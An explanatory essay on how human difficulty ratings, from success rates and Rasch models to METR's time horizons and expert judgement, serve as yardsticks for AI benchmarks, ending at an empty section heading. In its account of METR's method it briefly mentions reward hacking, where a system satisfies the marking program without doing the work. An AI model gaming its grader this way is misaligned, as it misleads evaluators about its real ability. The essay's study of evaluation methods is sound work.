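# Human Difficulty Ratings as a Yardstick for AI Evaluation: Validity and Cost

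## What difficulty means in a test

Companies, governments and researchers measure what an AI system can do mostly by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually the percentage of tasks the system solved. A score of 70% means little unless evaluators also know how hard the tasks are, because the same system might score 95% on an easier set and 10% on a harder one. Many evaluators judge difficulty by how people do on the tasks, for instance by the share of people who can solve a task or the time a skilled worker needs for it. Whether such human ratings are a good yardstick for machines is disputed, and collecting them costs money.

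Educational testers have faced the same problem for about a century. In *Best Test Design*, a handbook for test-makers, Wright and Stone (1979) imagine a person whose skill stays fixed taking five tests of that skill, each with eight questions. The most likely score is eight on a very easy test and zero on a very hard one. A test with seven questions just above the person's level gives a score of one, and a test with seven questions just below it gives a seven. The fifth test has the same average difficulty as the fourth, but its questions are spread over a wider range, and the expected score drops to five. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing the difficulty of each question, not just the average.

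### Items and anchors

Test-makers call a single question or task an *item*. *Ability* is how good a test-taker is at what the items test, and *difficulty* is how much of that ability an item calls for. Test-makers can't observe either directly, so they estimate both from records of which test-takers solved which items. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies these terms to AI, with the model as the test-taker and the benchmark as the test. When AI systems take the test, "difficulty" needs a qualifier. *Human difficulty* is how hard an item is for a stated group of people, and *AI difficulty* is how hard it is for a stated set of AI systems.

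An *anchor* is the outside reference that gives a difficulty scale its meaning, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. Evaluators use four:

- **Human performance.** People attempt the tasks, and the evaluator records how many succeed or how long they take. "Time horizons", which express an AI system's reach in hours of human work, rest on this anchor.
- **Expert judgement.** Someone who knows the field says how hard the task is. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write command-line tasks for AI systems, calls what is hard for a human expert a reasonable starting point.
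- **AI results.** A task is hard if AI systems fail it. No person needs to attempt it.
- **Task demands.** Raters describe what a task requires, whoever solves it. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can rediscover scientific findings, each task gets one to three points on each of three axes, such as how far the problem must be broken into parts, and a total of seven or more makes it "Hard".

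With an anchor for difficulty, "70% of the tasks" becomes a claim one can check, but its meaning depends on the anchor. The tasks might be ones that take an engineer an hour, that a panel of chemists called hard, that half of last year's AI systems failed, or that need a multi-stage study design. A task that is hard by one of these measures may not be hard by another. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style jobs on a computer, grades difficulty both by the estimated time for a skilled human user and by the average score of five AI models. Of the tasks in the hardest human band, 76.3% were also hard for the models, compared with 44.4% of those in the easiest human band.

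### The share of a group that succeeds

The oldest measure of an item's difficulty is the proportion of a sample of people who get it right. If 80 of 100 succeed, the item is easy, and if 8 succeed, it is hard. This proportion depends on the sample as well as the item. If older pupils take the same item, the proportion goes up. The psychometrician Harold Gulliksen observed in 1950 that there was still no systematic theory of how such figures change with the group. "Change the children and you have a new yardstick," Wright said in a 1967 lecture that Wright and Stone reprint.

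AI evaluation also measures difficulty by the share of test-takers that fail, and the measure has the same weakness there. *DARE* (2026), a study of automated software repair, defines the difficulty of a repair task as the number of AI agents that failed it divided by the number that tried. Its reference data come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Of the 175 agent configurations in the data, 125 attempted every task, so the ratios are comparable across tasks within that group.

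Success proportions are not comparable across benchmarks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, computed them for items from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using 66 models from before November 2023. They did the same for MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder, using 72 models from after June 2024. A substantial part of MMLU-Pro was very easy for the newer models. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the two sets of proportions to judge which exam is harder, because each set belongs to its own sample of models. A human sample at least comes from a population with a known make-up, whereas the "population" of AI models, as Truong and Koyejo remark, is whatever researchers happened to evaluate.

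### The Rasch model

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, ran into this problem in 1945 while standardising an intelligence test for the Danish Department of Defense. His answer, which he published in full in 1960, was to stop treating the success rate as the difficulty. He treated it as the joint outcome of two quantities, one belonging to the person and one to the item:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

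Here $P$ is the probability that this person solves this item. The fraction $P/(1-P)$ is the odds of success, the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and its natural logarithm is the *log-odds*. A 50% chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A 75% chance means odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.1, and a 25% chance means log-odds of about −1.1. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so people and items can be placed on the same line, measured in units called logits. *Logit and Probit*, a help page for the Rasch software Winsteps, gives the rule of thumb that a gain of 1.4 logits raises a test-taker's chance of success on an item from 50% to 80%.

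The table gives the formula's predicted success rates on two items for three groups of people, where everyone in a group has the same ability.

| Ability of the group | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |

In the middle column, the success rate rises from 50% to 88%, while the item's difficulty stays at 0. Judging difficulty by the share of people who answer correctly would give this one item three different difficulties.

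The success rate plotted against ability forms an S-shaped *logistic curve*, which is steepest where ability equals difficulty and flattens towards both ends. On the easier item, going from ability 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the success rate, while going from 4 to 5 adds about one. This is why a test gives little information about a test-taker who is far too strong or far too weak for it.

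Item difficulties can be estimated without first knowing people's abilities. Among people who solved exactly one of the two items in the table, the easier item is the solved one 2.7 times as often as the harder, both at ability 0 and at ability 2. The ratio is the same because ability enters both probabilities in the same way and cancels, leaving $e^{1}$, where 1 is the gap between the two difficulties. The gap can therefore be estimated from any sample, strong or weak, that contains enough people who solved only one of the two items.

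Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted a model of this form to 25 AI benchmarks. They chose it over the average failure rate because, they argued, difficulty should depend on how capable the failing systems are as well as on how many fail. That is right when different systems have attempted different items. But when every system has attempted every item, the plain Rasch model uses only the number of successes on each item, as Wright and Stone's algebra shows, and it puts the items in the same order as the failure rate does but spaces them differently.

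All of this holds only if the model fits the data, a condition that Truong and Koyejo stress. Suppose some AI systems met a question and its answer during training. Two systems that are equally able on everything else will then have different chances on that question, and no single number can serve as its difficulty. The same would happen on a larger scale if people and AI systems found different tasks hard: one difficulty value could not describe a task for both, however much data anyone collected. (Item response theory, the family to which the Rasch model belongs, has richer members in which items also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers, but they do not remove this problem.)

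The model also does not fix the zero point, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The scale gives distances between items, but interpreting any single point on it requires an anchor. For the same reason, a scale fitted to people and one fitted to AI systems are separate, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, until someone links them through shared items or test-takers. Winsteps advises plotting the paired values before linking the scales. If the points do not lie close to a straight line, the two tests may not be measuring the same thing.

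### Judging a difficulty scale

Researchers often compare two difficulty scales for the same tasks by computing a *rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, which measures how well the scales agree on the order of the tasks from easiest to hardest. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation ignores how far apart the tasks are on each scale. Suppose three tasks take people one minute, ten minutes and ten hours, and AI systems fail them 10%, 11% and 12% of the time. The rank correlation is 1, but the systems still complete the ten-hour task 88% of the time, so anyone who expected it to be beyond them would be wrong.

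A *confidence interval* is a range that expresses how uncertain an estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Its width depends on what one wants to estimate. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for the wider set are larger because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two systems can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider set it is supposed to represent, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

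*Reliability* means getting consistent results when a measurement is repeated, such as when the same raters rate the questions again a month later or an AI system takes the test a second time. Inconsistent ratings will correlate poorly with any other measure. The study by Keller and colleagues also estimated how hard the questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, were for 22 language models, and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people, but the weak relation alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

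*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure. A perfectly reliable measurement can still lack it. The textbook chapter *Validity* describes a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run, but whose scores reflect memory for particular solutions because its items came from a tutorial website that the top-scoring models had seen in training. Difficulty ratings can go wrong in the same way. A program that takes half an hour to compile will take about that long every time, so completion time would be a reliable measure, but *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* rightly distinguishes that wait from half an hour spent struggling with a problem.

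### Three uses of a difficulty scale

People want difficulty scales to rank tasks, to compare AI systems with each other, and to state an AI system's level in human terms. A scale may be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another, so anyone citing evidence for or against it has to say which purpose they mean.

Ranking tasks is the least demanding use of difficulty ratings. A benchmark designer who wants to drop easy items, or a company that wants to send hard tasks to a stronger model, needs little more than the order of the tasks. A high rank correlation is nearly all the evidence they need, provided the order holds for the systems in question.

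Comparisons of AI systems also depend on how test items are spaced in difficulty. Wright and Stone take two people a fixed distance apart in ability and give them five tests of eight items. The expected gap between their scores is eight points on one test, two on another and zero on the other three, solely because the items differ in difficulty from test to test. AI leaderboards are open to the same distortion. If two models do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones, a benchmark made mostly of easy questions will show a near tie. Sun and colleagues found that in 10 of their 25 benchmarks, spreading the items evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the whole difficulty range. An even spread is only a neutral default, and a hospital or a software firm might have good reason to want a different one, but few leaderboards show how their items are spread.

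This purpose requires no human data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts AI models and whole benchmarks on one scale using only benchmark scores. Its formula is close to Rasch's, in which a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. For simplicity, the method assumes that a single number can sum up a model's capability, though the paper acknowledges that this is false.

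Human terms are the most demanding way to state a level, because each point on the scale must be tied to a fact about a defined group of people. In Wright's lecture, the score that puts a test-taker at the 80th percentile among college men is at the 90th among high-school seniors and above the 99th among high-school juniors. "Human level" on an AI benchmark also depends on the reference group, according to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They propose using the whole world's population as the reference group. In the simplest version of their scale, one person in ten could solve an item at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. They decline to use AI systems as the reference group because that group changes too quickly. No test has ever sampled the whole world's population, so they start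 from published results on school and reasoning tests and have a language model estimate how everyone else would have done.

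## The case for measuring how people perform

Evaluators who measure difficulty by human performance value it because it is based on actual attempts at the task. An expert who calls a task hard may be mistaken, and a task that this year's AI systems fail may be routine for next year's. If six of ten engineers finished a task in about an hour, that result stays true whatever AI systems come later. Most readers also have a rough idea of what an hour of skilled work involves, whereas few understand logits. Even if a new task is far harder than the old ones, evaluators can place it on the same scale by having people similar to the original participants attempt it, without needing AI systems that have taken both tests.

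### Measuring who succeeds

Human success rates help interpret scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In 2023 the team that created it, led by David Rein, gave its 448 multiple-choice questions to two groups of people. Those who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on a question. Guessing would give 25%. A system that scored 34% was therefore doing about as well as skilled non-specialists with web access, and one that scored 65% was level with specialists. Leading models passed the specialists in 2024. By the end of 2025 they scored above 90% on the Diamond subset, where experts with doctorates had scored about 70%.

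The ARC-AGI benchmark uses human success rates to show where AI systems fail at problems people can solve. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For the second edition, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only evaluation puzzles that at least two people had solved within two tries. AI systems of the time solved only a few per cent, and the human results meant that these low scores could not be explained by impossible or badly posed puzzles. By December 2025 the best systems solved more than half of the puzzles.

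Evaluators can also vary how hard a task is for people and record the point at which they begin to succeed. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, a 2023 study, people saw an image flash on a screen and then named the object in it. The researchers rated each image by its *minimum viewing time*, the shortest viewing people needed to recognise the object. Easy images took only a brief flash, and hard ones took seconds. ImageNet and ObjectNet, two collections of photographs that were then standard tests, both contained too few hard images. Nearly 90% of models' performance on such benchmarks came from images that were easy for people. As the images got harder, the models' accuracy fell steeply while people's stayed steady. Models that learn from pictures and text together held up best. Overall accuracy had hidden this difference because it mostly measured performance on easy images.

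However, success rates are little help in comparing AI systems that outperform specialists, or tasks that nearly everyone can do. Once an AI system scores 90% on a test where specialists score 70%, the human data cannot distinguish it from an even better system. Nearly every programmer can pick out a shell script from a list of four files or convert a data file from one format to another, so both tasks have a success rate close to 100%, but the first takes about three seconds and the second about an hour. Completion time separates tasks that competent people can all eventually do, and it has no upper limit.

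### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, based its best-known measure on how long people take to complete tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) argued that ordinary benchmarks track progress poorly. Many consist of artificial problems, and their designers often pick tasks because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with people. Models also master each benchmark too quickly for any single one to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with o1, from 2024. Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring every system's ability in human working time instead.

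METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which file is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics processor. The longest tasks take around 30 hours. A program marks every task, and METR sets a threshold for success on tasks with graded scores. Some tasks are variants of each other, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword, so METR gives less weight to each task that has many variants.

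METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The 2025 study used more than 800 human attempts, an average of between four and five for each of its 170 tasks, which took 2,529 hours in all.

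METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes, so one very slow worker has less influence on the geometric mean. Using the geometric mean is also equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the times, which suits the fitted curve because it uses logarithms too. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

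The AI systems attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to software that lets it use tools and see the results of its actions, and tunes this set-up on a separate, smaller group of tasks. It then runs the system six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, in which a system satisfies the marking program without doing the work.

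Finally, METR fits a curve for each system. It is the logistic curve of the Rasch model, with human time in the place of estimated difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - b\,\log_2(\text{minutes})$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the system completes a task, and "minutes" is the task's human time. The base-2 logarithm rises by one each time the human time doubles, so the system's log-odds of success fall by $b$ with each doubling, and $a$ is its log-odds on a one-minute task. Fitting the curve finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that best match the system's successes and failures. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The log-odds are 0 there, so $\log_2(\text{minutes}) = a/b$.

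Suppose a system has $a = 6$ and $b = 0.75$. Then $a/b = 8$, and the 50% horizon is $2^8 = 256$ minutes, a little over four hours. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39. Solving $6 - 0.75\log_2(\text{minutes}) = 1.39$ gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. The table shows the predictions for other tasks.

| Human time | Log-odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
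| 4 minutes | 4.5 | 99% |
| 32 minutes | 2.25 | 90% |
| 64 minutes | 1.5 | 82% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | −1.5 | 18% |
| 4,096 minutes (about 68 hours) | −3 | 5% |

Kwa and colleagues describe the method as an inversion of item response theory. METR sets task difficulties beforehand from human times, rather than estimating them from the answers, and then estimates only how the AI system responds to them. The right-hand side of the formula is $b$ times the difference between $\log_2(\text{horizon})$ and $\log_2(\text{minutes})$, so the horizon corresponds to ability in that theory. Because the formula doesn't include other AI systems, a new release doesn't change any task's difficulty. The method assumes that each doubling of human time lowers an AI system's log-odds of success by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time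 horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this assumption fails for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes.

The curve's fixed shape also affects the estimated horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the fit is very sensitive to how a system does on very easy tasks. A system that fails a few trivial tasks gets a flatter curve, which tends to raise its 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the worked example, changes of that full size would cut the 50% horizon from 256 minutes to 166 and raise the 80% horizon from 71 minutes to 142, closing most of the gap between them.

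### What the number means

A 50% horizon of four hours describes the difficulty of tasks, which METR expresses as the time people take to do them. It does not mean that a system can work alone for four hours. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up.

A 50% horizon of four hours describes a model's average success on four-hour tasks, and its chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time predicted its average success in that range quite well, but not which tasks it would fail.

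Unlike most jobs, the tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or its code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer; someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields of work, though at quite different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A reported horizon is therefore incomplete unless it names the set of tasks, just as a percentile is incomplete without a named population.

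Human task times give a more reliable estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long they are. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, at around 50 minutes, and found that the best horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long but followed a similar trend. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Even a tenfold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at that pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, while the horizons changed a good deal more. However, the trend is unaffected only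 if the errors are similar across tasks, and errors that grow with task length would change it too.

### The November 2026 update

Early in 2026 METR's tasks began to be too easy for the best systems, even though METR had expanded the collection in January to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In March the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few failures on the longest tasks, the data could hardly show the model's limit. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

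*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's response, came out on November 20. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original collection, and the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at a seven-month doubling time. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours in January, and by March Cotra was guessing more than 100. A 40-hour work week falls between the two.

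These results rest on weaker human data than the 2025 study did. According to Faisal, the human completion times in the new collection are mostly estimates, so for the longest tasks the scale depends on someone's judgement of how long the work would take rather than on observed human performance.

Going from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes about 5.6 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.6 months. Suppose the measured times for short tasks are right, but the estimates for long tasks are twice the true times. The 40 hours become 20, which removes one doubling and raises the doubling time to about 4.4 months. That would still be much faster than the long-run trend in the 2025 paper. An error of this size would therefore change conclusions about the level of today's systems far more than conclusions about whether progress has sped up.

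Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see some improvement in designing evaluations. It rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

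These results do not amount to a second, slower time horizon, because METR has only a few such tasks and no program can mark them. Its staff judged quality instead of simply counting completions. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told *MIT Technology Review* that tasks of this kind are much harder to study and especially to quantify. The results do establish that the week-long horizon applies to work with a checkable answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

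Company data suggest the same. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original collection. Faisal also cites a calculation that the writer and investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, so the multiples are rough, and people disagree about what the gap means. But a gap that large is a good reason not to apply METR's figure directly to everyday work.

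### Whether a longer task is a harder one

The main conceptual objection to time as a yardstick is that how long a task takes doesn't always reflect how hard it is. Copying out a telephone directory by hand takes days but no particular skill, while a short proof may depend on an idea that most mathematicians would never have. The results on philosophical arguments support this objection. Scoring an argument need not take a person long, so length is a poor explanation of why the models did badly.

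METR first defends its measure by narrowing what counts as a long task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. It treats searching an enormous text for a few facts the same way. METR wants long tasks that nobody can trivially split, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. This definition excludes the telephone directory example but does not address the short proof example.

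Length itself may also make tasks harder for AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post on the original study, reports that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps. Models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. Accumulated errors can produce this kind of decline even when the steps get no harder. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from a mistake has an 80% chance of finishing a 22-step task and a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. This account fits fairly well with Kwa and colleagues' view that horizons grew mainly because models became more reliable and adapted better to mistakes, along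 with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

So the time people take on a task partly measures endurance. That makes it useful for judging whether an agent can complete a project without help, because a fatal mistake on the sixtieth step means the agent has failed, but less useful for judging whether it can have a difficult idea.

Cotra considers time horizons the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, but doubts that they will keep their meaning as tasks grow to weeks and months, because longer projects are easier to divide among people. Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, since each action depends on everything that came before it. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they overlap, and one person working through the day is probably the fastest way to do it. On a month-long project, several people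 can work on separate pieces at once, and writing down how the pieces fit together may help. Projects that take years of labour almost always consist of smaller milestones. Cotra concludes that few tasks are a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long, with the possible exception of a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year before a breakthrough.

If that were entirely right, the scale would have a ceiling in practice. A system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. Whether its horizon was two weeks or two years would then make little difference to what it could achieve. Cotra points to agents that, given very precise specifications, had already written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform. Such projects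 would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons at the time.

Cotra thinks the extreme version is probably false. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole that a list of assignments can't fully capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers to manage without that grasp might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than any human team would tolerate. The argument is strongest for software with a precise specification and weakest for work whose goal becomes clear only along the way.

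One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring tasks instead by the calendar time that a large team would need. A team of a thousand would need one hour for the thousand mathematics problems, which matches METR's answer without a special rule about what counts as one task. A bug that only one person can work on at a time would still take as long as it takes one person. A month-long project made of separable pieces would shrink to about the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, plus the time the team spends on coordination.

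Team time is closer to what people mean by a task's intrinsic difficulty, but it would be much harder to observe. An evaluator can hire four engineers to attempt an eight-hour task separately. To measure team time the same way, the evaluator would have to assemble several large teams, give each the same project, and decide how large the teams should be and how much shared experience they may have. Most team times would therefore be estimates, as most of the human times in METR's newest collection already are.

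## The case for asking experts

METR's newest collection relies on estimates because its longest tasks would take a person a week or more. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI built with METR, has the same problem. In each task, an AI system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, and Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Three attempts at this task would therefore take 6 to 51 weeks of work. An engineer who knows this kind of software could read the documentation and give an estimate the same day.

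Experts can rate the difficulty of some tasks that evaluators can't time people doing. If only a handful of specialists could solve a mathematical problem, there are too few people to sample. Paying chemists to make a nerve agent would be irresponsible, but a chemist can explain which steps are hard. Even when evaluators can pay people to attempt a task, the attempts may fail and yield no completion time. On METR's longer tasks, people often failed more than half the time. Experts can also rate a task before any AI system has tried it, so a benchmark's designers can find out early whether they have enough hard tasks.

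Expert judgement can also show how much of a long task an AI system has completed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps. Among models released up to February 2026, the best run completed 22 steps, or 69% of them. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 hours out of 14 for the whole attack, which is only 43%. (Later models completed the whole attack.)

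### Four ways to ask

The simplest procedure is direct rating, in which a judge places each item on a scale, say from 1 ("very easy") to 5 ("very difficult"). Each point needs a definition, or one judge will give a 3 where another gives a 4. One rating form for an English reading test defined a "moderate" item as one that about half of test-takers would get right. It also listed features to consider, such as rare words, confusing phrasing and whether the answer had to be inferred.

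Judges can instead estimate how long a task would take a particular kind of worker, but they need rules about which work counts. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) set such rules for a language model that estimated how long recorded coding sessions would have taken a person. For instance, the estimates had to leave out work the user abandoned and bugs that only the AI agent would have introduced. Estimates also depend on their starting point. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) based many of its estimates on the fastest teams' times in hacking competitions. Peters later agreed that this could be a significant reason the resulting AI time horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

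The *Angoff method*, described by the American psychometrician William Angoff in 1971, is a standard way to set the pass mark of a professional exam. The judges first agree on what a borderline candidate is like, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every item, the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each item and add up the averages. Suppose the averages on a five-item test are 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%. They sum to 3.0, so a borderline candidate should get three items right, which becomes the pass mark.

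Each estimate also places the item on a Rasch scale, relative to the borderline candidate's ability. A 30% chance of success puts the item 0.85 logits above that ability, and a 90% chance puts it 2.2 logits below. An AI evaluator could use the same procedure with "an engineer in their first year" as the borderline candidate. The result would be more informative than a label such as "hard" because it would measure difficulty for a specific kind of person.

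In *pairwise comparison*, a judge sees two items at a time and decides only which is harder. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, turns the decisions into a score for each item:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a judge calls item A harder than item B, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two items' scores. This is the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the person. If judges call A harder than B in 75% of comparisons, A's score is 1.1 higher than B's. If they also call B harder than C 75% of the time, the model predicts that they would call A harder than C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

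Judges can skip most pairs of problems. *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) used language models as judges. Its largest set, 1,876 algebra problems, contains 1,758,750 possible pairs, but 33,768 comparisons were enough for a fairly stable difficulty ranking. At one minute each, those comparisons would take one person about 563 hours, so the method suits human judges only when the set is small or there are many judges.

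Ballon and colleagues note that comparisons often give more reliable rankings than separate ratings. This is probably in part because a strict judge and a lenient judge can rate the same item differently and still agree on which of two items is harder. But the scores computed from comparisons don't give hours or success rates, and the distances between them reflect how consistently judges agree rather than how much harder one task is. If every judge sees that a 20-minute task is harder than a 10-minute one, the formula pushes the gap between their scores towards infinity.

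### How accurate the judgements are

Educational testers can check experts' judgements against the success rates of real candidates, and the judgements have proved mediocre. In a study Impara and Plake published in 1998, 26 teachers estimated how their own pupils would do on each item of a science test. The Angoff method requires estimates for borderline pupils, but the teachers predicted those pupils' results less accurately than the whole group's, and they were not very accurate at either.

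In 2025 two raters, an experienced English teacher and someone with some background in literacy research, judged the difficulty of 20 reading items on a five-point scale. Researchers already had answers from 2,019 test-takers. The rank correlation between ratings and observed difficulty was 0.29 for one rater and 0.52 for the other. Four AI models rated the same items, with correlations from 0.19 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4. The 95% confidence interval around 0.52 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the sample of 20 items is too small to show that the best model was a better judge than either person.

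The two people agreed only moderately. Their weighted kappa was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Averaging ratings from more judges would make them more reliable. If we treat 0.54 as the reliability of a single judge, the standard formula for averaging gives a reliability of about 0.85 for five judges.

Averaging ratings does not remove errors that the judges share. Both raters and all four AI models underestimated how hard the items were. Experts tend to underestimate how hard something is for people who know less, and this *expert blind spot* can also distort the ranking of tasks. Nathan and Petrosino found in 2003 that trainee teachers with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems, although pupils' results did not follow that order.

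Feedback improves experts' estimates. Sayın and Bulut found in 2024 that experts predicted the difficulty of reading items better after receiving feedback, and organisers of Angoff panels often show judges real success rates between rounds. But judges may simply copy the data. Clauser and colleagues tested this in 2009 by giving judges correct success rates for some items and altered ones for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases, so their agreement with data they have already seen is poor evidence that they can judge difficulty. New AI benchmarks usually have no such data to show judges.

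### Expert labels in AI benchmarks

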